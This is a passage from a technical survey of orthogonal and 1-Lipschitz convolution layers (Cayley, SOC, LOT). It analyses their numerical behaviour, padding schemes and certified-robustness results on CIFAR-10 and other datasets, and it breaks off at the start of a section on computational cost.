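The objection about determinants applies fully to the Cayley layer at the four frequencies where the matrices are real. SOC covers slightly more matrices at those frequencies because its full series includes rotations by 180°, which the Cayley transform can approach but not reach.

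Xu and colleagues say that LOT can represent any orthogonal convolution, because an orthogonal W is its own polar factor. The argument requires that the parameter V can equal W. If V is a 3 × 3 kernel, the argument covers every 3 × 3 orthogonal convolution, including those that BCOP misses. The polar factor of a small kernel usually spreads across the image, so LOT also produces some, but not all, wider filters.

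With one channel and a signal of length 4, LOT can represent a one-pixel shift exactly, but the Cayley layer cannot. The shift is the filter (0, 1, 0, 0), and LOT produces it when V equals that filter. At the highest frequency, the shift multiplies the signal by −1. The Cayley layer always multiplies it by +1 there, whatever the weights or kernel size, because a real 1 × 1 skew-symmetric matrix is zero.

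### Near-singular weights

The polar factor is undefined for a singular square V, and close to such a V it can change abruptly. Consider training that gradually moves weight from the first entry of a filter to the second, starting from the identity (1, 0, 0, 0) and heading for the shift (0, 1, 0, 0). The coefficient at frequency 2 is the first entry minus the second, so it passes through zero halfway:

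| V | Coefficient at frequency 2 | Its polar factor | LOT filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 1 | (0.861, 0.346, 0.139, −0.346) |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) | −0.02 | −1 | (0.346, 0.861, −0.346, 0.139) |

V moved by a distance of 0.03, and the LOT filter moved by a distance of 1.

With several channels, the determinant plays the role that the sign plays here. The following argument is not from Xu and colleagues. At frequency zero, the per-frequency matrix V is the sum of the kernel's weight matrices over all positions, so its determinant is real. The polar factor of V has determinant +1 if det V is positive and −1 if det V is negative. As the weights change continuously, det V can change sign only by passing through zero, where V is singular.

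The jump at that point is as large as possible. Let Q and Q′ be real orthogonal matrices with determinants +1 and −1. Then QᵀQ′ has determinant −1 and therefore an eigenvalue of −1, so some nonzero vector u satisfies Q′u = −Qu. Crossing a singular V therefore reverses the layer's response to at least one mixture of channels.

The same barrier exists at the other three real frequencies of an image with even height and width. At the remaining frequencies the determinant is complex, so V is singular only when both the real and imaginary parts are zero. V can go around such points during training, but W still changes quickly near them. When the smallest singular value of V is s, a small change in V can change W by 1/s times as much. In the Cayley layer, a change in A never changes the output matrix by more than twice as much.

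When V is far from singular, LOT has the advantage that it has nothing like the Cayley layer's slow region near the eigenvalue −1. For any unitary matrices P and R, the polar factor of PVR is P times the polar factor of V times R. The polar factor's sensitivity to changes in V therefore depends only on the singular values of V and is the same around every unitary matrix.

The barrier also limits how much LOT gains from its wider coverage. A layer that starts at the identity has determinant +1 at all four real frequencies. If training moved continuously and LOT computed the exact polar factor, the determinants would stay at +1, as they do in the Cayley layer.

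Stopping Newton's iteration after ten steps softens the barrier. Z₁₀ is a polynomial in the entries of the rescaled V and V*, so with several channels the layer's matrix passes continuously through a singular matrix instead of jumping. For a real 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, the second entry of the output falls from 0.53 to −0.53 as s falls from 0.01 to −0.01. The layer temporarily loses orthogonality in one direction, but training gets a gradient across the barrier that the exact polar factor would not provide. The iteration magnifies that gradient by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

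### Smoothing the training

Xu and colleagues report that deep LOT networks are hard to train. They plotted the loss of a 20-layer network along two random directions in the space of its weights and found a rough surface, which became much smoother with residual connections. The surface for SOC was smooth with or without them. They suggest that SOC has a residual connection built in, because the series for exp(A) begins with the unchanged input. Near-singular matrices are a likely cause of LOT's roughness, because the polar factor is sensitive near them. Xu and colleagues do not make this connection, and nobody has shown that the rough parts of the plot coincide with small singular values.

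One remedy is to start from V = I. Xu and colleagues do this in every layer except the bottleneck layers, which start from random weights. They say these bottleneck layers have equal numbers of input and output channels, presumably a misprint for unequal numbers, since only a square matrix can be the identity.

Random matrix theory may explain why this division works, though Xu and colleagues do not discuss it. A random square matrix usually has one singular value close to zero. For 64 channels and independent complex normal entries, the smallest value after rescaling is typically about 0.004, and ten steps raise it only to about 0.2. A layer initialized this way would be far from orthogonal and very sensitive to its weights. With V = I, all 64 values start at 0.354 and converge to 1 in six steps. Random rectangular matrices are less of a problem. A stride-2 layer from 64 to 128 channels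 has 256 inputs after the pixels are rearranged, and its smallest singular value starts near 0.08 and reaches 1 within ten steps.

The Cayley layer needed no special initialization. Trockman and Kolter used the standard random one and saw large differences only when they changed its variance by orders of magnitude.

The other remedy is a residual connection around the intermediate layers, y = ½x + ½f(x). Trockman and Kolter had trained the weights of this average, but Xu and colleagues found that fixing them at one half was enough. In the 20-layer network, the connections raised LOT's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 1.4 points but did not help SOC.

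Like any such average, these connections lose part of the layer's orthogonality. If f is a LOT convolution with an eigenvalue at angle θ, then, ignoring the activation, the average multiplies the corresponding eigenvector by a factor of size cos(θ/2), which is 0.71 at 90° and zero at 180°. The block therefore maps any eigenvector with eigenvalue −1 to zero, even though LOT, unlike the Cayley layer, can represent that eigenvalue. The average also halves the effect of any abrupt change in W, which may partly explain why it smooths the loss.

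### Rounding errors and 64-bit evaluation

Xu and colleagues sometimes found Newton's iteration unstable when they ran many steps in 32-bit arithmetic. They do not explain why, but a plausible cause is that forming VV* squares the singular values of V. A singular value of 0.0001 becomes an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than the rounding error of about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit numbers near 1. In layers with more outputs than inputs, some eigenvalues of VV* are exactly zero before rounding. Rounding can therefore make an eigenvalue slightly negative, which leaves the iteration with no real square root to approach.

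Suppose one eigenvalue becomes −10⁻⁷. Each step then multiplies the corresponding eigenvalue z of Z by (3 + 10⁻⁷z²)/2. This factor starts close to 1.5, so z is only about 58 after ten steps. But the factor grows with z, which reaches about 4,600 after 20 steps and exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number around step 25. This would explain why the trouble appears with many steps and why ten are usually safe.

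Updating Y and Z together avoids another source of error. Huang and colleagues update a single matrix, replacing B with (3B − B³A)/2, which in exact arithmetic gives the same matrices as Z. Near the solution, however, each step can multiply a small error in B that links two directions with singular values s and rs by a factor as large as |1 − (r + r²)/2|, which is 54 for r = 10. A similar first-order calculation shows that errors do not accumulate in this way in the coupled updates, but it leaves out rounding in VV* itself, which affects both versions.

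A lower limit on singular values keeps the Cayley layer accurate in 32-bit arithmetic, but LOT's iteration has no such limit and runs on whatever V training produces.

Xu and colleagues therefore compute W once for evaluation, after training. They convert the transformed kernel to 64-bit numbers, run Newton's iteration, and store the result in 32-bit form. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are about 10⁻¹⁶, which would postpone the overflow in the example to about step 50. The certificate applies to the stored matrices, so errors in the 32-bit iteration during training can affect the final network's accuracy but can't invalidate its certificates.

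## Wrap-around at image edges: LOT's padding and cropping

The Cayley layer and LOT both produce circular convolutions, as does any linear layer that applies a separate matrix at each frequency. Shifting an image with wrap-around multiplies all the coefficients at a given frequency by the same complex number, which commutes with the matrix applied there. Shifting the input with wrap-around thus shifts the output in the same way, and any linear layer with this property is a circular convolution. Changing the unitary matrices therefore cannot remove the wrap-around.

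### Opposite edges as neighbours

With circular convolution, a 3 × 3 filter centred on a pixel in the leftmost column also reads three pixels from the rightmost column. If a photograph has sky along the top and grass along the bottom, a filter that detects horizontal boundaries will find a false one where the grass wraps around to meet the sky.

On a 32 × 32 image, 124 of the 1,024 output positions of a 3 × 3 filter (12%) use pixels wrapped around from an opposite edge. The share grows as the network shrinks the image, to 28 of 64 positions (44%) at 8 × 8 and 12 of 16 (75%) at 4 × 4. These figures are too low for the Cayley layer and LOT, because orthogonalization usually enlarges their filters. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* lists the full input size as the effective kernel size of both layers, so every output pixel can depend on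 every input pixel.

In 2021, Trockman and Kolter expected circular convolution to have little effect on performance if the subjects of the images tend to be centred. The edges of such images are mostly background, so mixing them should do little harm. They added that Li et al. and Sedghi et al. had also used only circular convolutions.

### Padding, convolving and cropping

Xu and colleagues considered zero padding better for most neural networks and found a way to approximate it. For a w × w image and a k × k kernel, the LOT layer works as follows.

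1. Add k rows or columns of zeros on every side of each input channel, which makes the image (w + 2k) × (w + 2k).
2. Pad the kernel with zeros to the same size.
3. Take the Fourier transform of both, compute the polar factor at each frequency with Newton's iteration, and multiply.
4. Transform back and keep only the central w × w pixels.

For a 32 × 32 image and a 3 × 3 kernel, the larger grid is 38 × 38, which raises the number of frequencies from 1,024 to 1,444. The padding is meant to ensure that a filter running past one edge of the larger grid reads the added zeros instead of pixels from the opposite side of the image.

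The certificate remains valid. Let P be the matrix that adds the margin of zeros, so that Pᵀ removes the margin, and let W be the circular convolution on the larger grid. The whole layer is T = PᵀWP. For any input x:

- ‖Px‖ = ‖x‖, because the added zeros contribute nothing to the sum of squares.
- ‖WPx‖ ≤ ‖Px‖, because W is 1-Lipschitz.
- ‖PᵀWPx‖ ≤ ‖WPx‖, because cropping only removes squares from the sum.

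Together these give ‖Tx‖ ≤ ‖x‖. Since T is linear, the same inequality applies to the difference between two inputs, so T is 1-Lipschitz. The proof uses only the fact that W is 1-Lipschitz. It therefore still holds if Newton's iteration stops early or the numbers of input and output channels differ, and the same padding would work for a Cayley layer.

Strict orthogonality does not survive. If W is orthogonal, then

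‖Tx‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖m‖²

where m is the part of WPx that lies in the margin. A shift by one pixel is the simplest example. W moves the last pixel of each row into the margin, where cropping deletes it. An image that is zero except in its last column therefore becomes entirely zero, and T has singular values of 0. Gradients can shrink in the same way, because the backward pass multiplies by Tᵀ = PᵀWᵀP, which also pads, convolves and crops.

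The loss is limited when the image is large compared with the margin. T preserves the length of every input for which m = 0. On the 38 × 38 grid, the margin has 1,444 − 1,024 = 420 positions, so with c input and c output channels, m = 0 imposes at most 420c linear conditions on the 1,024c numbers in the input. At least 604 of every 1,024 singular values are therefore exactly 1. The same calculation guarantees only 28 of every 256 for a 16 × 16 image and none for an 8 × 8 image, where the margin has more positions than the image.

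### The remaining link between edges

Orthogonalization usually spreads LOT's k × k filter over the whole padded grid, so the added zeros don't completely block wrap-around, as they would if the filter stayed k × k. Each row of the grid has length w + 2k and wraps around, with 2k zeros between the right edge of the image and the left. The left edge is therefore 2k + 1 steps past the right edge, and a filter weight at that distance still links the two. For a 3 × 3 kernel the distance is 7, compared with 1 without padding. This follows from the published algorithm, although Xu and colleagues say the wrap-around reaches only the added zeros.

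How much the padding helps depends on how quickly the filter's weights shrink with distance. The example here is a single row of 32 pixels with one channel and a two-entry kernel, so k = 2 and the padded ring has length 36. The table gives the weight of the leftmost input pixel in the rightmost output pixel.

| Kernel V | Without padding (distance 1) | With padding (distance 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −0.225 | −0.007 |
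| (1, 0.9) | −0.27 | −0.073 |

Padding weakens the link by a factor of about 33 for the first kernel but less than 4 for the second. The second kernel's smallest Fourier coefficient is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first, so it is closer to singular and its polar factor spreads further. A wider margin would weaken the link more, but the filter grows with the grid, so no fixed margin removes the link for every kernel. The link disappears when V is already orthogonal, as it is in the layers that start from the identity, because LOT then leaves the small kernel unchanged.

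### The effect on certified accuracy

Xu and colleagues trained a 20-layer LOT network on CIFAR-10 with and without the padding. The table also includes their result for SOC in the same architecture.

| Layer | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, circular | 61.15 | 43.83 | 28.78 |
| LOT, padded and cropped | 63.54 | 47.15 | 32.12 |
| SOC | 61.87 | 45.79 | 31.08 |

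Padding raised certified accuracy by 2.4 points at the smallest radius and by 3.3 points at the other two. These gains are hard to reconcile with the expectation that wrap-around matters little. Without padding, LOT trails SOC at all three radii by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but with padding it leads by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

But the experiment doesn't directly test the 2021 view. Trockman and Kolter used a network with only four convolutional layers, so the wrap-around had fewer layers through which to spread inwards from the edges. Xu and colleagues report one number per setting and don't give the spread between runs, although a difference of more than three points is unlikely to be only noise.

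Besides changing the link between opposite edges, padding marks where the image ends. A circular convolution treats every position alike, so it cannot detect the edges on its own. With a margin of zeros, later layers can work out where a pixel lies in the image, and some of the gain may come from this information. The ablation cannot separate the two effects, but it shows that a layer can lose some of its orthogonality and still certify more images.

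### Why ordinary zero padding fails

It might seem simpler to orthogonalize the filter on the original grid and then apply it with ordinary zero padding. This breaks orthogonality and can also invalidate the certificate. The Cayley filter (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) from the earlier example is orthogonal on a ring of four pixels. Treat its last entry as the weight of the next pixel, which is the same thing on the ring:

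y_j = ½x_j − ½x_{j−1} + ½x_{j−2} + ½x_{j+1}

With zero padding, every term that would wrap around disappears. The matrix becomes

| Output | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| y_1 | −½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| y_2 | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| y_3 | 0 | ½ | −½ | ½ |

Three of the four rows are now shorter than 1, and the last two rows have inner product −¼ instead of 0. The singular values range from about 0.56 to 1.12, so the layer can lengthen a perturbation by 12%, and a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant of 1 is wrong. Deleting individual weights can increase the largest singular value because some of the deleted weights cancelled others. LOT's cropping is safe because it deletes whole rows and columns of an orthogonal matrix, which cannot increase the largest singular value.

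A convolution with BCOP's kernels also stays 1-Lipschitz under zero padding, though it is no longer orthogonal. The kernels are small and orthogonal under circular convolution at any input size, so zero padding gives the same output as adding a wide enough margin of zeros, convolving circularly and cropping.

Padding mistakes are easy to make in code. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) list mismatched padding among the errors their tests should catch. On small inputs, the tests build the convolution's full matrix and compute its singular values directly.

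### The limits on zero-padded orthogonal convolutions

No other filter would solve the problem, because an orthogonal convolution with zero padding can only mix channels within a pixel. Li and colleagues had already shown this, and Achour and colleagues proved it for equal and unequal numbers of channels, provided that the stride is 1, the output is the same size as the input and the image is at least as large as the kernel.

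They also considered convolutions without padding, which compute an output only where the whole kernel fits inside the image. For kernels larger than one pixel, no such convolution preserves the length of every input. In one dimension with a single channel and the filter (a, b, c), only one output uses the first pixel, with weight a, and only one uses the last, with weight c. Preserving the length of inputs that are nonzero only at the first or only at the last pixel therefore requires a² = 1 and c² = 1, which contradicts the condition a² + b² + c² = 1 for an interior pixel.

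For these reasons, Achour and colleagues used circular padding, and they say they did not choose it to make the Fourier transform available. Their results do not rule out approximately orthogonal convolutions with other kinds of padding. LOT's padded layer partly achieves this, but the shift example shows that it is not always close to orthogonal in every direction.

If a bound on the Lipschitz constant is enough, one can keep ordinary zero padding and rescale the kernel. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives an upper bound on the largest singular value of a zero-padded convolution. The method repeatedly replaces a matrix A with A*A, which squares its singular values, and after t steps takes the 2ᵗ-th root of a norm of the result. With a suitable norm, this estimate is never below the true value and converges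 to it quickly. For a convolution, each step only requires convolving the kernel with itself, without building the layer's large matrix. Dividing the kernel by the bound makes the layer 1-Lipschitz but, as with spectral normalization, not orthogonal.

SOC achieves orthogonality with zero padding by giving up the requirement that the finished layer be a convolution. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* builds the layer's skew-symmetric matrix from shifts that do not wrap around, and the exponential of that matrix is still orthogonal. For example, the filter that computes y_j = a·x_{j−1} − a·x_{j+1} on three zero-padded pixels has a skew-symmetric matrix. With a = π/(2√2), or about 1.11, its exponential is

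| Output | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_0 | 0.5 | −0.707 | 0.5 |
| y_1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 |
| y_2 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. But the two end pixels keep half of their own value and the middle pixel keeps none, so the weights depend on position. The result is therefore not a convolution and does not contradict the theorem of Achour and colleagues. The Cayley transform of the same skew-symmetric matrix would also be orthogonal, but with zero padding the Fourier transform no longer splits that matrix into small blocks. Computing the Cayley transform would require solving a linear system as large as the whole image, whereas SOC needs only repeated convolutions.

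## 2022: certified accuracy of LOT networks, depth and unlabelled data

Xu and colleagues tested the padded LOT layer in LipConvnets, a family of 1-Lipschitz networks with 5 to 40 layers that earlier work had used to test SOC. LOT certified more CIFAR-10 images than SOC at every depth, but much of its lead comes from parts of the network other than the inverse square root.

### Certified accuracy by depth

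For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs. Both the LOT and SOC networks used a regulariser that rewards wide margins and an activation with trainable parameters, both taken from earlier work. The LOT networks also had residual connections, which were left out of the SOC networks because they did not help there. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

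| Layers | SOC, clean | LOT, clean | SOC, certified at 36/255 | LOT, certified at 36/255 | LOT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.31 | 76.34 | 60.37 | 62.07 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 76.23 | 76.50 | 62.57 | 63.12 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 76.39 | 76.86 | 62.96 | 63.84 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 76.34 | 77.12 | 62.63 | 64.30 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 75.21 | 76.83 | 61.98 | 64.49 | 2.51 |
| 30 | 74.23 | 77.12 | 60.64 | 64.36 | 3.72 |
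| 40 | 72.59 | 76.75 | 59.04 | 63.50 | 4.46 |

LOT's certified accuracy changes little with depth. It rises by 2.2 points from 5 to 20 layers, then falls by 0.8 points by 40 layers. SOC peaks at 15 layers and is 3.9 points lower at 40. LOT's lead grows by 2.8 points between 20 and 40 layers, entirely because SOC declines. At their best depths, LOT reaches 64.49% and SOC 62.96%, a difference of 1.5 points.

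Xu and colleagues attribute the larger lead in deep networks to LOT's greater expressiveness, but residual connections could also explain it. These connections help deep networks to train, and only the LOT networks had them. Xu and colleagues tested LOT without them only at 20 layers.

They also report a single number for each setting. In Trockman and Kolter's smaller networks, certified accuracy with orthogonal layers had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points over five runs. If LipConvnets vary by a similar amount, the 0.55-point lead at 10 layers could be chance. The leads at 20 or more layers are probably real.

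### The certificate regulariser and the Householder activation

Both additions come from *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021). Its SOC results are identical to those in the LOT paper at every depth, so Xu and colleagues probably copied the published figures. If so, LOT's measured lead includes any effect of differences between the two groups' software.

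The regulariser addresses a weakness of cross-entropy, which gives a network little reason to widen a margin once the image is safely classified. It subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2)

Here the margin M is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, and γ sets the strength of the reward. If only one wrong class competes with the true one, a small increase in M lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 1/(1 + e^M), which is 0.45 at M = 0.2, 0.35 at M = 0.6 and 0.05 at M = 3. With γ = 0.5, the regulariser adds 0.35 to this rate at every positive margin. Unlike the hinge loss, it does not stop rewarding increases once the margin reaches a target.

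The maximum in the formula removes the regulariser for misclassified images, for which M is negative. Singla and colleagues first tried the formula without the maximum and found that the penalty on misclassified images was too strong and kept the certificates of correctly classified images small. They chose γ using 5,000 images held out from training. In a five-layer network, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy at 108/255 from 26.92% to 31.88% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.82% to 75.30%. With γ at 1, certified accuracy was 34.60% and clean accuracy was 73.86%.

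The activation generalizes MaxMin. It acts on a pair of channel values z = (z₁, z₂) and has one trainable angle θ:

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and (I − 2vvᵀ)z otherwise, with v = (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2))

The matrix I − 2vvᵀ is a Householder reflection, which mirrors a point across the line through the origin perpendicular to v. The activation leaves points on one side of this line unchanged and reflects points on the other side across it. At θ = 90° the line is z₁ = z₂ and the reflection swaps the two values, which gives MaxMin. Training starts from this angle and adjusts it separately for each pair of channels.

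Singla and colleagues also proved that if a continuous activation applies one orthogonal matrix on one side of a plane through the origin and a different one on the other, the two matrices must differ by the reflection across that plane.

The next table separates the additions and the residual connections in 20-layer networks.

| Layer | Residual connections | Both additions | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
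|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | no | no | 76.90 | 61.87 | 45.79 | 31.08 |
| SOC | yes | no | 76.97 | 61.76 | 45.46 | 30.29 |
| SOC | no | yes | 76.34 | 62.63 | 48.69 | 36.04 |
| LOT | no | no | 77.16 | 62.14 | 45.78 | 30.95 |
| LOT | yes | no | 77.86 | 63.54 | 47.15 | 32.12 |
| LOT | yes | yes | 77.12 | 64.30 | 49.49 | 36.34 |

Without the additions, LOT has a certified accuracy of 63.54% at 36/255, compared with 61.87% for SOC. This lead of 1.67 points is the same with the additions. At 108/255, the additions matter far more than the choice of layer. They raise SOC's certified accuracy by 5.0 points and LOT's by 4.2, which reduces LOT's lead from 1.0 point to 0.3.

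Xu and colleagues do not report the two additions separately, but Singla and colleagues did for SOC. At 20 layers the activation made almost no difference and the regulariser produced the whole gain. At 40 layers the activation alone raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 54.39% to 58.12%, and the regulariser then raised it to 59.04%. The additions therefore offset part of SOC's decline with depth. Without them, LOT leads SOC by 8.3 points at 40 layers.

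### A reported flaw in the activation

Boissin and colleagues warn in their Orthogonium paper that the original Householder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2 and was therefore √2-Lipschitz. If the activations in the LOT networks had the same flaw, the networks' certificates would be useless, because twenty such activations would raise the Lipschitz bound to (√2)²⁰, or 1,024, and shrink every certified radius by that factor.

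The definition does not have this flaw. Two points on the same side of the line keep their distance, because the activation either leaves both in place or reflects both. If x and y lie on opposite sides, let p be the point where the straight segment between them crosses the line. The activation leaves p in place, so

‖σ(x) − σ(y)‖ ≤ ‖σ(x) − p‖ + ‖p − σ(y)‖ = ‖x − p‖ + ‖p − y‖ = ‖x − y‖

The activation is therefore 1-Lipschitz without any extra factor.

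Orthogonium's code also points to an unnecessary correction. It appears in DEEL's *activations*, a documentation page from the research project behind the library. The code keeps or reflects each pair of values and then divides the result by √2. With θ = 90°, it turns (3, 1) into about (0.71, 2.12), which reduces the length from 3.16 to 2.24. (It reflects the opposite side of the line from the published definition, which does not affect the Lipschitz constant.)

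Boissin and colleagues report that all singular values equal 1 after the correction, but in this code they equal 0.71. The division keeps certificates valid but shrinks signals and gradients at every activation. By the same argument, the code's second-order version, which has four regions instead of two, is also 1-Lipschitz before the division.

According to their appendix, the library tests activations by computing the matrix of partial derivatives at random inputs and checking that its singular values do not exceed 1. The appendix does not derive the missing factor or give measured values for the uncorrected activation.

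Xu and colleagues used the first-order version, so their certificates are sound if their program follows the definition. DEEL describes the division as a correction to the original implementation, and that program could still contain an error. Such an error would not affect the 63.54% result, because that network did not use the Householder activation.

### The residual connections

Most of LOT's lead at 20 layers depends on residual connections. Without them and without the additions, LOT certifies 62.14% of the images at 36/255, 0.27 points more than SOC. At the two larger radii, it trails SOC by 0.01 and 0.13 points. Padding is just as important, since LOT with circular padding certifies fewer images than SOC.

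These results give little reason to think the polar factor by itself makes a better classifier than SOC's exponential. Xu and colleagues also offer visual evidence that the LOT network is more expressive. For 16 randomly chosen neurons in the last hidden layer of each network, they started from random images, adjusted each image to maximize a single neuron's output, and judged the pictures from the LOT network more meaningful. They did not measure the difference.

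### The Cayley layer at the same depths

Xu and colleagues chose SOC as their baseline because it had outperformed the other 1-Lipschitz layers, and they did not train any Cayley networks. LOT and Cayley layers can still be compared indirectly, because Singla and colleagues had trained LipConvnets with Cayley and BCOP layers. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, without the regulariser or the Householder activation.

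| Layers | Cayley | BCOP | SOC | LOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.92 | 58.01 | 59.18 | 61.76 |
| 10 | 57.99 | 58.48 | 60.86 | 62.54 |
| 20 | 51.88 | 52.10 | 61.87 | 63.54 |
| 30 | 38.68 | 43.39 | 59.06 | 62.76 |
| 40 | 27.90 | 38.86 | 54.39 | 62.69 |

The Cayley layer is 11.7 points behind LOT at 20 layers and 34.8 points behind at 40. These gaps don't isolate the effect of using the polar factor instead of the Cayley transform, because the LOT networks also had residual connections and padding against wrap-around. The training settings may also have suited the Cayley layer poorly. Trockman and Kolter's network, with only four convolutional layers, reached 59.16% certified accuracy after they tuned its learning rate, which is higher than any of the Cayley LipConvnets.

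Trockman and Kolter had suggested that the advantage of orthogonality might appear only in deeper networks. Cayley and BCOP layers are orthogonal by construction, yet their networks get much worse beyond 10 layers, and the 40-layer Cayley network has a clean accuracy of only 51.26%. Orthogonality was therefore not enough to make the deep networks train well. Orthogonal layers keep gradients from shrinking, so shrinking gradients are probably not the cause. The experiment does not show whether orthogonality helped at these depths, because it has no non-orthogonal layer for comparison.

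### Unlabelled images

Xu and colleagues also trained networks with 500,000 additional unlabelled images. They first trained a LOT network on the labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to assign a class to each unlabelled one. They then trained a second LOT network on both sets together. The table shows the effect at 20 layers, with both additions.

| Layer | Unlabelled images | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
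|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | no | 76.34 | 62.63 | 48.69 | 36.04 |
| SOC | yes | 70.95 | 61.72 | 51.78 | 42.01 |
| LOT | no | 77.12 | 64.30 | 49.49 | 36.34 |
| LOT | yes | 71.86 | 62.86 | 52.24 | 42.39 |

For LOT, training on extra unlabelled images raises certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 36.34% to 42.39% but lowers it at radius 36/255 from 64.30% to 62.86%. Clean accuracy falls by 5.3 points, but the correct answers have wider margins. The network certifies 59% of its correct answers at radius 108/255, compared with 47% for the network trained only on labelled images.

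Wrong labels may explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images, so the first network labelled ten out of every eleven images in the combined set. If it is wrong as often on the unlabelled images as on the test images, about 114,000 of its labels are wrong.

The abstract of the LOT paper reports an improvement from 36.04% to 42.39%, but the first figure is for SOC without the extra images and the second is for LOT with them. SOC reaches 42.01% with the same images, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the data. With 15 layers instead of 20, SOC reaches 42.53% and LOT 42.71%.

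Xu and colleagues also proved a theorem about when such training helps. It covers tasks with two classes and assumes that small alterations almost never change an image's true class. A second assumption is that the images within a class are well connected. If one takes any sufficiently small group of them and adds every image that small alterations can link to it, the enlarged group must be at least c times as probable as the original, where c is greater than 3. The theorem also requires that the first network mislabels less than a third of each class. It then bounds the second network's error by

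(4/(c − 1)) · e + ((2c + 2)/(c − 1)) · μ

where e is the first network's error and μ is the probability of an image whose true class small alterations can change. The bound applies to a network that minimizes a particular loss, which combines agreement with the assigned labels and consistency under small alterations. With c = 9 and μ = 0, the second network makes at most half as many errors as the first.

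Xu and colleagues expected the second network to have the lower error in most cases, but the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the first network mislabels less than a fifth of every class. The factor 4/(c − 1) is below 1 only if c is greater than 5, and the theorem caps c at 1/a, where a is the largest share of any class that the first network mislabels.

The 20-layer LOT network misclassifies 23% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so at least one class has an error rate of at least 23%. Even if one applies the two-class theorem to ten classes, this error rate limits c to at most about 4.4, which makes the bound larger than the first network's own error. The theorem therefore doesn't predict an improvement on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell.

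A second theorem gives a lower bound on the average certified radius. This bound rises as the network agrees more closely with the assigned labels and becomes more consistent. The theorem does not compare training with and without unlabelled images, so it cannot explain why certified accuracy rose only at the larger radii.

The extra images helped little on CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the first network, which classified fewer than half of the images correctly. Such a network mislabels more than a third of at least one class, which violates the theorem's third assumption.

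### Other datasets and architectures

For CIFAR-100, both kinds of network used a third technique from Singla and colleagues, called last layer normalization. It scales each row of the final weight matrix to length 1 but no longer requires the rows to be perpendicular. If the predicted class has row w_t and score s_t, and another class i has row w_i and score s_i, then s_t − s_i changes by at most ‖w_t − w_i‖ per unit of perturbation. The certified radius is therefore the smallest value of (s_t − s_i)/‖w_t − w_i‖ over all other classes i. When the rows are perpendicular, the divisor is √2, as in the usual rule.

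The technique matters more with 100 classes because changing one of the perpendicular rows forces changes in all the others. It raised the 20-layer SOC network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 29.34% to 33.48%. With all three techniques, LOT reaches 35.21% and SOC 34.77%. Without them, LOT reaches 32.17% and SOC 29.34%, so the techniques remove most of LOT's lead. At 40 layers with the techniques, LOT reaches 34.59% and SOC 32.57%.

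On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, the 20-layer LOT network has a certified accuracy of 22.02% at radius 36/255, compared with 21.27% for the SOC network, both without the additions. LOT's lead is similarly small at other depths, and the two are practically equal at 10 layers. Clean accuracy is only about 33% for both.

Xu and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in their tables, so the reported certified accuracies do not cover it. LOT kept 29.45% accuracy at 20 layers and 28.67% at 40, while SOC kept 26.17% at 20 layers and 11.68% at 40.

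A ResNet-18 adapted to use LOT layers did worse than the LipConvnets. Xu and colleagues replaced the convolutions of this common residual network with LOT layers and its residual sums with averages, and restricted its batch normalization so that it could not rescale the data. On CIFAR-10, without the additions, the network reached a clean accuracy of 68.85% and a certified accuracy of 45.46% at 36/255, 18 points below that of the 20-layer LipConvnet. Like Li and colleagues, they argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has less need for features that keep gradients stable. They add that it also needs less protection against overfitting.

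## What one matrix computation per frequency costs, 2021 to 2024

The accuracies reported so far do not reflect training time. After every weight update, a Cayley or LOT layer must compute a new unitary matrix for each frequency. The computation therefore grows with the number of pixels as well as the number of channels, which limits the size of network that is practical to train.

### Arithmetic and memory

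A layer with c input and c output channels has c² filters, and both methods pad each filter to the size of the image, n × n. The fast Fourier transform takes about n² log n operations per filter, or c²n² log n in total. Inverting a c × c matrix, or multiplying two of them, takes about c³ operations. There are n² frequencies, so the matrix work takes about n²c³ operations, and storing one matrix per frequency takes n²c² numbers. With 128 channels and a 32 × 32 image, the matrix work is more than ten times that of the transforms.

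Conjugate symmetry nearly halves the matrix computation and the memory, since for even n a layer needs to process only n(n/2 + 1) of the n² frequencies. The table uses this count for 128 channels, where each matrix has 16,384 complex entries of eight bytes each.

| Image | Matrices | One copy of the spectrum | A 3 × 3 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
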